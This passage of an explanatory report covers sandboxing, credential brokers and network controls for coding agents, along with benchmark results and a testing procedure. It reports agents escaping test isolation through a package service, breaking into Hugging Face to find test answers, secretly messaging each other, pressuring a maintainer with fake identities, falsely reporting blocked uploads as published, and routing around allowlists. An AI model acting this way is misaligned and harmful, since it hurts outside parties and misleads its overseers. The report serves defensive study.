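An agent can also send data out through the model provider. The provider's API may offer file storage on a shared account, or a web search that runs on the provider's computers and never passes through the proxy. SplitBench therefore sends model requests through a relay that by default forwards only requests for the model's output. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the connection to Anthropic stays open even when the user sets network access to "None". Traffic from MCP connectors goes through Anthropic's servers, so the session's host list does not restrict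 it, and Anthropic recommends removing connectors that a session does not need.

A proxy has to examine individual requests to distinguish harmless from harmful traffic to the same host. Joos and Pradel point out that a system-call monitor can't distinguish installing a package from sending stolen data to an attacker, since both are connections to some address on port 443. Their AgentBouncer lets processes connect only to the machine itself and to AgentBouncer's proxy, which examines each request's method (such as GET to read or DELETE to delete), web address and content.

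| Control | What it can check | Can it tell listing servers from deleting one? |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall on numeric addresses | Address and port | No |
| Proxy that checks host names | The name of the service | No |
| Proxy that decrypts traffic | Method, web address and content of each request | Yes |

Most traffic is encrypted, so a proxy of the last type must decrypt it, check it and encrypt it again. Anthropic explains that this requires installing the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment, so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real service. The proxy can then read everything the agent sends, including any secrets, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. It can also miss leaks; for example, a filter that searches for the database password won't recognise it if the agent has encoded it.

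### Keeping the GitHub token outside the sandbox

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a fresh virtual machine. The agent has to read private repositories and push changes to them, but the user's GitHub token never enters the machine. By default, Anthropic hosts the machine and stores the token in encrypted form on its own servers. A push then works as follows:

1. Git, running inside the virtual machine, has a limited credential for Anthropic's GitHub proxy.
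2. When the agent runs `git push`, Git sends the change and this credential to the proxy.
3. The proxy verifies the credential and checks where the change is going. It accepts pushes only to the session's current working branch.
4. If the push passes, the proxy replaces the limited credential with the user's real token and forwards the change to GitHub.
5. GitHub checks the real token in the usual way.

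The proxy also limits GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to the session. An agent that follows a planted instruction to overwrite the shop's main branch therefore fails at the third step, even though the real token might allow the overwrite. The same checks would apply to anyone who stole the limited credential.

The proxy does not check the code, so the agent can still push a harmful change to its working branch. Pull requests, which propose merging one branch into another, work as normal. The shop should therefore keep a GitHub rule that requires a second person to approve changes to the main branch.

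This arrangement covers only GitHub. Anthropic's cloud environments have no dedicated store for other secrets, and any command in a session can read the environment variables that users set. Anthropic advises against putting credentials in these variables. If the shop's developer put the cloud token in one, the agent would have the same power over the order database as the agent in the microVM.

### A broker for the cloud provider

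On a developer's own machine, Claude Code can keep other credentials from sandboxed commands by masking them. The command receives a placeholder instead of the token, and the proxy inserts the real value in requests to hosts the user has chosen. Anthropic notes that the proxy must decrypt traffic to do this, which is still an experimental setting. If this setting is off, the provider receives the placeholder and the login fails, but the token does not leak.

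Requests to Amazon's cloud need an extra step because they do not contain the secret key. The client uses the key to calculate a signature from the request's contents, and the service repeats the calculation to check it. The proxy recognises the placeholder for the access key and signs the request again with the real credentials. Some requests, including streaming uploads, fail because the proxy cannot re-sign them.

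Masking has settings that are easy to get wrong. If the user does not specify which hosts should receive the real value, the proxy supplies it to every permitted host, so it could replace the cloud token's placeholder with the real token in a request to GitHub. To mask only part of a file, the user supplies a pattern to find the secret, and if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the whole file readable.

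Masking also controls only where the token goes. A request to delete the order database goes to the right host, so the proxy would attach the real token and the provider would delete the database. The shop needs a broker that also checks the operation. Anthropic lets users replace the built-in proxy with one that applies their own rules. In a simplified format, the shop's rules might be:

```yaml
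host: api.cloud.example
token: cleanup              # stored outside the sandbox
forward:
  - GET /servers
  - GET /servers/*/activity
  - DELETE /servers/staging-test-1
  - DELETE /servers/staging-test-2
  - DELETE /servers/staging-test-3
  - DELETE /servers/staging-test-4
otherwise: refuse
```

As in the two-stage clean-up, the agent starts with only the two GET rules, and the shop adds the DELETE rules after the developer approves the four names. When the agent runs `cloud server delete staging-test-1`, the broker finds a matching rule, attaches the token and forwards the request. A request to delete `staging-images` or the order database matches no rule, so it never reaches the provider.

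The effect on the agent's authority can be written as an extension of the earlier union of credentials. *C* is still the set of credentials the agent can read, and *R*(*c*) the operations that credential *c* permits. Let *B* be the set of credentials that the broker holds, and *F*(*b*) the operations for which it will forward a request with credential *b*. The agent can then perform

⋃ *R*(*c*), over all *c* in *C*, and ⋃ (*R*(*b*) ∩ *F*(*b*)), over all *b* in *B*.

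With masking alone, *F*(*b*) contains every operation at the chosen host, so the agent can do everything the token permits. The shop can reduce the agent's authority with stricter forwarding rules, which shrink *F*(*b*), or with a narrower token, which shrinks *R*(*b*). Doing both protects the order database if one has a mistake. The broker should never forward a request that creates a new token, because the provider's reply would give the agent its own credential, adding it to *C*.

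Rules like the shop's depend on how the provider built its API. Requests to Railway's API name the operation, such as `volumeDelete`, in the body. A rule based on the URL could not distinguish a deletion from a harmless request, so the broker would have to read the body.

A team can avoid decrypting traffic by giving the agent specific tools instead of a general connection. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the agent has no route to the interface that controls the Kubernetes cluster. Tool servers outside its environment hold the credentials and make the changes. Railway's MCP server also offers a fixed set of tools, and the user chooses which projects the tools cover. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong resource, so Abdelwahab's claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

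### Limiting the loss from a wrong deletion

The developer may approve the wrong server, or a broker rule may be too broad, so the shop should set up its cloud account so that a wrong request does limited damage and people can reverse it.

Putting staging and production in separate accounts would be the largest improvement. A staging token would then be invalid in production, even if the agent or the broker made a mistake. But separation protects only resources that are in the right account, so the shop should check which systems use each resource before moving anything. The bucket `staging-images`, for example, belongs with production despite its name.

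Restricting access to an environment does not always block deployments to it. On Railway, administrators can stop other team members from viewing an environment's settings or logs, but those members can still deploy to it by pushing code. An agent that can push to the branch used for production may therefore be able to change production without a production token.

Backups need a different credential from the data they protect, so that one request cannot delete both. At PocketOS, one request first appeared to have done so. The shop could copy its order database every night to an account that neither the agent nor the ordinary production tokens can access. If a deletion came at a random time of day, the shop would lose 12 hours of orders on average, and up to 24. More frequent copies would reduce the loss.

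Reviewing a change plan lets people stop a mistake before it happens. Railway's dashboard shows the user a list of proposed changes, and none take effect until the user deploys them. The PocketOS agent bypassed this feature by calling the API directly. A plan is therefore a reliable safeguard only if the agent's credential can propose changes but not apply them. At the shop, a separate job with its own credential could delete the four servers after the developer approved the plan. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization* adds that an approval should lapse if the request changes before it runs.

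Delayed deletion gives people time to undo a mistake. Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended this delay to its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Users can cancel a deletion during the delay.

A delay before permanent deletion helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deleted the shop's photographs and the provider took them offline at once, customers would complain within minutes, but the shop might not notice a missing archive of old invoices for months. If the agent deleted something at six o'clock on a Friday evening, a 48-hour window would close before anyone returned to work on Monday. The agent's token should not allow it to shorten the delay or empty the provider's equivalent of a recycle bin.

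A delay on deleting volumes does not protect data from an agent that logs in to the database and deletes the orders row by row. The volume would stay in place, but the orders would be gone, and the shop could recover them only from a backup. Neither the delay nor a backup can recall an email, a payment or a leaked password once it has left the shop's systems.

### Agents under test that reached real systems in 2026

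In July and August 2026, several AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that agents had acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had asked the agents to attack simulated targets and had turned off some of the usual safeguards, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do this. But they show how network controls can fail or be missing.

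| Tests | Intended network access | Why agents reached outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | Only a service for installing software packages | They broke through the isolation |
| Irregular's tests for AI companies | None | A misconfiguration left the internet open |
| AISI's test | The open internet | AISI had given them access |

OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection, but they could contact an internal service that downloaded software packages and kept copies. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents found a previously unknown flaw in this service and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents had also used the package service to exchange messages,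 although they were supposed to work separately.

The package service needed internet access for its own work, so an agent that took control of it gained that access too. OpenAI has since added controls meant to prevent a single compromised service from opening a route to the internet. The shop's broker needs similar protection. It should be able to contact only the cloud provider, so that an agent that takes it over can't use it to reach anything else.

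Monitoring also failed. An internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the alert that led OpenAI to discover the intrusion came only on 19 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that using ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. That result is encouraging for everyday use, though OpenAI was testing its own product.

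Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, had mistakenly left internet access open in its tests, so the agents did not have to break out of their test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website in Irregular's tests, and Meta reported a similar intrusion, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). Shepparton News reported that an Irregular spokesperson called the intrusion at Meta the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed.

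The prompts wrongly told Anthropic's models that they had no internet access, so the models at first took the real systems for part of the simulation. One model continued its attack after recognising that a system was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, though it criticises how far one model went. The misconfiguration supports this assessment, but Anthropic also has an interest in it.

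AISI's case was different because the isolation did not fail. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also distinguishes a misconfigured environment from one with deliberate internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

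In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. As with the cloud token in the microVM, the sandbox worked, but the agent could act through a connection that people had deliberately opened.

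AISI says several things contributed: the task was hard, some runs wrongly led the agent to believe it had no permitted solution, and nobody had told the agents to stay off outside systems. Willison was most surprised that AISI had run these agents without any network sandboxing. AISI says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations. It is now adding them to its cybersecurity tests, along with live monitoring, and will require a reason for granting internet access.

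A list of permitted hosts might not have been enough. The agent that tried to plant the code used GitHub, which also hosts many tools that such a test might need. If AISI had permitted GitHub for downloads, a proxy that checked only host names could have relayed the malicious proposal too. To allow only downloads, AISI would have needed a proxy that examined each request and blocked new accounts, messages and code changes.

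## Testing the controls and comparing what they stop

Irregular meant its test environment to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. Other controls can also fail unnoticed, for example when a sandbox cannot start or a masking pattern matches nothing. To find out what a control stops, a team has to run an agent with and without the control and compare what happened to the files and services. The same runs also show how much legitimate work the control prevents.

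### Ten controls in 40 products

In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) first checked 40 coding-agent harnesses for ten controls, including command lists, path limits, network isolation and audit logs. Three language models and two researchers separately rated all 400 combinations of control and harness, using documentation and, where available, source code. They confirmed that the control was present in 205 combinations and absent in 83. The evidence was inconclusive for the other 112.

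Of the 205 confirmed controls, 109 are off until the user turns them on. That count includes automatic approval, one of the ten types of control, which is safer off because it removes protection. It is off by default in 26 of the 30 products that have it. Without it, 83 of 175 controls (47 percent) are off by default. Read-only mode is nearly always off by default, while 20 of 22 audit logs are on.

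For closed-source products, 53 percent of the ratings remained unsettled, compared with 16 percent for open-source ones. A company using a closed-source product may therefore have to run tests just to learn whether a control exists.

### 2,500 runs with the controls on and off

Zhu and colleagues then tested nine of the controls in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, GitHub Copilot and gptme, an open-source agent. They left out audit logs, which record actions but do not stop them. All six products used the same model, GLM-5.2, on 23 tasks. Each combination of task, product and setting ran ten times in a fresh container.

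Every task combines a legitimate request with planted material that steers the agent towards harm. In one, the user asks for a scheduler that retries failed jobs. The project's maintenance notes falsely list emptying the job queue as a required part of the repair, and its release notes include an instruction to upload a build token. The agent can finish the work without doing either. After each run, a program makes nine checks on the requested work and five for harm, such as whether the recovery snapshots are gone.

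The attack success rate is the share of harm checks that find the attacker's intended effect. Task completion is the share of checks on the requested work that pass. The table includes only products the researchers could test both with and without the control.

| Control | Tasks | Products | Attack success, off → on | Task completion, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 2 | 6 | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
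| Network isolation | 2 | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 2 | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | 2 | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 2 | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path limits | 4 | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 3 | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Project trust | 4 | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
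| Prompt-injection filter | 2 | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Automatic approval is the only row where "on" means less protection. When it was off, another model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the permission requests, so the 29.2 percent figure does not show how well a person would have answered them. The reviewer and its criteria were the same for every product, yet attack success ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7 percent in Codex. The products probably differ in which actions they submit for approval.

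The benefit of skipping approval also varied. In Gemini CLI, task completion rose by only 2.3 percentage points, while attack success rose from 3.3 to 100 percent. In Qwen Code, task completion rose from 50.0 to 94.6 percent, so the reviewer had been blocking much legitimate work.

These attack rates are high partly because of the model and the style of attack. In Trajectory Labs' tests for Anthropic, attacks on three Claude models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time with permission checks bypassed. The changes within a row are therefore more informative than the rates, though the changes may also differ with another model.

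### When the work and the attack need the same thing

Network isolation stopped nearly every attack but reduced task completion by about a quarter. It caused 162 more checks on the requested work to fail, and 161 of those involved work that required a network connection. The results of checks on local code hardly changed.

In one task, the agent had to install a package from a registry. Installing it also ran a hidden script that sent data to the attacker. With Claude Code's network isolation on, the agent could not reach the registry, so neither the installation nor the theft happened. A proxy that allowed connections only to the registry could in principle have let the installation proceed and blocked the upload.

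Read-only mode similarly reduced task completion, but mainly on work that changes files. Completion fell from 82.3 to 24.5 percent on a task to build part of an ordering application, but only from 54.2 to 50.0 percent on an audit. With the mode off, only 10 of 120 harm checks found anything, so there were few attacks for it to stop.

Limiting which MCP tools an agent can call does not prevent it from misusing the tools that remain. In two of the three tasks, the attack tried to get the agent to call a tool it did not need, and restricting the available tools reduced attack success from 83.3 to 8.3 percent. In the other task, false database records led the agent to misuse tools it could still call, and attack success fell only from 81.7 to 77.1 percent.

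Project trust determines whether a harness accepts the settings and instructions that come with a repository. Gemini CLI did not start in an untrusted folder, which accounts for the entire drop in task completion. The other four products completed all their tasks, and the success rate of attacks against them fell from 75.8 to 50.4 percent.

### Denylists that work and denylists that break

Here, denylists reduced attack success to 1.3 percent and improved task completion. This result seems to contradict Chen and Lin, who found gaps in 69.0 to 98.6 percent of real denylists. Task completion improved because the attack had also been making tasks fail. In Qwen Code and Copilot, for example, reports no longer contained material from a signing key, so they passed checks they had previously failed.

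Only one of the two denylist tasks provides evidence, though, because in the other no agent performed the harmful action even without a denylist. On the informative task, the attack success rate fell from 83.3 to 2.5 percent with a denylist. The average also leaves out two products whose built-in lists users cannot switch off. In one of these, gptme, 80 percent of the attacks on that task succeeded with the list active, about the same rate as in products with no list.

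The rest of the difference comes from what the two studies looked for. In the benchmark, planted notes recommended a particular step, and when the denylist blocked it, the agent still had a legitimate task to do. Chen and Lin searched for any other command with the same effect. A denylist can therefore be useful against an agent that gives up after trying the obvious command, but not against one that keeps looking for alternatives.

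Agents were more persistent against allowlists. In one run, Qwen Code blocked a planted script, and the agent then ran it through Python, which the allowlist permitted. In another run, the agent completed the same work without the script, so the workaround was unnecessary.

### Path limits with full effect or none

The average for path limits hides two very different results:

| Product | Attack success without path limits | Attack success with path limits |
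|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0% |
| gptme | 90.0% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Qwen Code | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Cannot be turned off | 95.0% |
| GitHub Copilot | Cannot be turned off | 90.0% |

For Codex, Zhu and colleagues switched between full access and a sandbox that allows writing only in the project and temporary folders. Their list of typical settings does not say what they switched in Claude Code. Its operating-system sandbox is opt-in, as *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, also notes. If Zhu and colleagues changed only a permission rule for Claude Code's file tools, the lack of any effect is unsurprising, because the attacks used helper scripts, which such a rule does not cover.

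The result therefore shows that a setting described as a path limit may leave the shell unrestricted, not that Claude Code's sandbox fails to limit paths. In a white paper on coding agents, the security company NCC Group adds that sandbox modes and permission modes interact, which makes it harder to tell what an agent may do. Testers should record the product's exact settings and version, and attempt the forbidden write through both the shell and the file tool.

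### Why the rows are not a ranking

Each control was tested on its own tasks and attacks, so the attack success rates in the main table, 1.3 percent with denylists and 50.0 percent with allowlists, can't be compared directly. Without the controls, the denylist attacks succeeded 41.7 percent of the time and the allowlist attacks 98.1 percent. The attacks used to test read-only mode succeeded only 8.3 percent of the time without it, so it could not have lowered their success rate by more than 8.3 points.

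The measured effect of a single control also depends on the task. With allowlists on, attack success was 71.7 percent on a task about reading command-line options and 28.3 percent on one about formatting tables. A different mix of tasks could therefore change how the controls rank in the table. The number of products tested also varies, from six for most controls to one for the prompt-injection filter.

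Ranking the controls would require running the same attacks against each one. Rashidi's survey found that such comparisons are rare. None of the eleven papers it covers on isolation or access control tests one against the other, although its search was not exhaustive. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark covers both but tests them on different tasks, so it does not compare them directly either.

### Permissions and isolation on the same tasks

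In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) gave one agent the same tasks with no added control, with a guard, with a sandbox, and with both. The guard checked each proposed tool call before it ran. The sandbox cut off the network and made certain files read-only. When both were in place, a program outside the sandbox sent any network request that the guard had approved.

| Controls | Attack runs with harm, pilot | Harmless tasks completed, pilot | Attack runs with harm, larger test | Harmless tasks completed, larger test |
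|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard only | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox only | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard and sandbox | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The sandbox alone prevented all the observed harm, but the agent could not complete any harmless task that needed the network. Adding the guard and the outside program restored those tasks but also allowed some of the harm, because it reopened a route that the sandbox had closed. The guard checked where each request was going but not what it contained, so the outside program delivered secrets to an approved address.

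The study used only one model, and its larger test ran 30 tasks twice each. It is good evidence that such a combination can fail, but not of how often it would fail elsewhere.

Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, tested controls against 74 scripted attacks, on the assumption that an attacker already controlled the agent completely.

| Controls | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless operations completed | Longer workflows completed |
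|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 74 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist | 66 of 74 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 of 74 | 46 of 46 | 7 of 7 |
| Commey's own system | 2 of 74 | 43 of 46 | 4 of 7 |

The command sandbox, which Commey modelled on those in current products, stopped ten attacks that the allowlist had missed. Many other attacks succeeded because the sandbox let programs read the whole computer and confined only the commands, not the agent's own process. Commey's system confines both and checks which file or program a request will actually affect. It held another 14 attacks for a reviewer.

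These numbers count kinds of attack, some of which may be rare, so they don't mean that an allowlist fails 89 percent of the time in practice. Commey also designed the attacks and the system that did best. Building the tests and reviewing the code exposed eight flaws in that system, which Commey then fixed. A team that writes its own rules can expect to find flaws too.

### What strict isolation costs without an attack

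Isolation can make an agent slower and less successful even when nobody attacks it. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 89 ordinary command-line tasks under increasingly strict limits. The strictest policy allowed access to only a short list of network hosts, made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

Under that policy, every model's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by 16.0 to 167.3 percent. Grok 4.5 kept the most of its success but had the largest rise in cost. Agents that failed because of the policy mostly ran out of time or produced a wrong solution, and seldom stopped early to report the obstacle.

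Some of the loss was unavoidable because seven of the 89 tasks required something the policy forbade. Those tasks could account for as much as 7.9 points. A team whose agent fails more often in a sandbox should check whether the tasks can still be completed there before attributing the failures to the model.

### A procedure for testing one's own set-up

The methods of these studies can be combined into a test that a small team could run. For the online shop, it might go as follows:

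1. **Build a copy with nothing real in it.** Use a disposable virtual machine that can contact only the model provider, and keep that outer limit in every run. Put in a copy of the repository, invented passwords and tokens, and a small local program that imitates the cloud provider and records each request. Give every run new dummy secrets so that a leak can be traced to it.
2. **Write tasks in pairs.** One version is an ordinary clean-up. The other adds a trap, such as a storage bucket with a misleading name, a stronger token in an old file, or a planted instruction. Include harmless tasks that need the network.
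3. **Decide what counts as harm and as success.** Harm might be a deletion request for anything except the four test servers, a dummy secret in the provider's records, or a change to a protected file. Success might be that the four servers are gone and everything else remains.
4. **Probe the controls without the agent.** From inside the sandbox, try a forbidden write and a forbidden connection, then a permitted one of each. Davidovich and colleagues make such checks before every run and cancel it if a restriction is not active. Then complete each harmless task by hand or with a script under the full restrictions, to confirm that it is possible.
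5. **Run the tasks with the controls off.** If a trap never causes harm here, a later result of zero says nothing about the control. A script that performs the harmful action directly can still test whether the control blocks it.
6. **Repeat with permissions only, isolation only, and both.** Keep the model, product version and tasks the same, and reset the machine after each run.
7. **Judge each run by its effects.** Compare the files before and after, and read the imitation provider's records.
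8. **Repeat the test after any change** to the model, the harness, the policy or the sandbox.

The seventh step matters because an agent's report and a control's log can both mislead. In one of Singh and Srinivasa's experiments, a content check blocked four uploads, and each time the agent reported that it had published the file. A control's log can show a blocked request but omit a second one that got through by another route.

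The test's detector can also miss harm. Singh and Srinivasa's detector missed three leaks because the secret was encoded in a form it did not recognise. They found the leaks later by decoding the saved requests, so a team should keep full records. Other effects appear only after the session ends, when a developer's editor or another tool runs a file the agent left behind, so Commey's tests also cover later use of the project.

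For each run, the team should record harm and task completion together:

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | The result the team wants | Looks like success unless somebody checks |
| Task not completed | The control may be too strict | The worst result |

Separate averages for task completion and harm can hide runs in which the agent completed the task and also caused harm. In Singh and Srinivasa's pilot, the agent completed the requested work in all 70 attack runs, including the 11 that caused harm. Counting only harm would leave out the requested work that a control prevented.

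Runs that break for technical reasons need to be counted separately. In another of Singh and Srinivasa's tests, 12 of 80 runs had no valid score because the model that judged tool calls returned unreadable answers, which the harness treated as refusals. Counting these runs as successful blocks would have made a faulty guard look effective.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the shop runs its test 30 times with all the controls on and sees no harm. The true failure rate could still be substantial. If each run has a probability *p* of causing harm, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in *n* runs is

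(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95 percent limit, applied earlier to Uchibeke's payment tests, is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good once *n* is above about 30.

| Runs without any harm | True rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
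| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 30 clean runs, the agent might still cause harm in nearly one run in ten. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, the shop needs about 300 clean runs. If the agent causes harm in one of the 300, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 1.6 percent.

Codex's path limits stopped all 40 attacks in Zhu and colleagues' benchmark, but by the same calculation their true failure rate could still be as high as 7 percent. The sandbox in Singh and Srinivasa's larger test had no failures in 36 attack runs, so its true failure rate could be as high as 8 percent.

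Even these limits are optimistic, because the 36 runs were not fully independent: they were 18 tasks run twice each. Running one task 300 times gives a precise estimate for that task but little information about others. The shop would learn more from running 30 different traps ten times each, although the simple formula would then understate the uncertainty. It can also save runs by testing fixed rules separately. If a broker always refuses a certain request, a few scripted attempts will confirm it, and the shop can use the repeated runs to test what the model chooses to do.

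### A reviewer followed by a sandbox

Results for separate controls also help to estimate what two of them would stop together. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 dangerous commands, each of which a reviewer examines before it runs in a sandbox. The figures below are assumptions for illustration:

- The reviewer blocks 90 percent of the commands. This is close to the 89 percent that auto mode's classifier blocked in Anthropic's study.
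- The sandbox blocks 99 percent of commands whose target is outside its boundary, such as the SSH keys on the laptop.
- The sandbox blocks none of the commands that reach their target through a permitted connection with a valid token, such as a request to delete the order database.
- The two controls fail independently.

If *N* is the number of commands, *r* the share the reviewer blocks and *s* the share the sandbox blocks, the number that cause harm is

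*N* × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*).

Of 1,000 harmful commands, the reviewer lets 100 through. If their targets are outside the sandbox boundary, the sandbox stops 99 of them and one causes harm (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 1). If the agent has a valid token for the target, the sandbox stops none of them and all 100 cause harm.

The reviewer's quality matters far more in the token case. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. If the reviewer refused commands at that rate, about 9 would cause harm outside the boundary without the token, compared with 864 with it.

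Real work would mix the two kinds of command. If 700 of the 1,000 targets were outside the boundary and 300 were reachable with the token, about 31 commands would cause harm with the 90 percent reviewer, and 30 of those would use the token. A perfect sandbox would reduce that total by less than one. A narrower token that made the provider refuse 99 percent of the 300 requests would reduce it to about 1.

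### When both controls miss the same commands

The multiplication is valid only if the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the sandbox's. Under the assumptions above, the sandbox would fail on 10 of 1,000 commands with targets outside its boundary. If those ten are spread evenly across the 1,000, the reviewer catches nine. But if all ten are among the 100 that the reviewer misses, ten commands cause harm, even though each control's overall failure rate is unchanged. At best, the reviewer catches all ten. To account for any such overlap, *s* should be the share that the sandbox blocks among the commands the reviewer has approved.

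The failures are likely to coincide for several reasons. A harmful request to a permitted service may look harmless to a reviewer and also comply with the sandbox's rules. A reviewer's approval can remove the sandbox altogether, as when Codex asks to rerun a blocked command with full access. Both controls may also depend on the same mistaken assumption, such as that everything labelled "staging" is disposable.

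In Singh and Srinivasa's pilot, the guard alone allowed harm in 2 of 14 attack runs and the sandbox alone in none. The combination still allowed harm in 2 of 14, because requests the guard approved bypassed the sandbox. Multiplying the two separate rates would have predicted no harm. A team that relies on several controls should therefore test them together, in the arrangement it will use.
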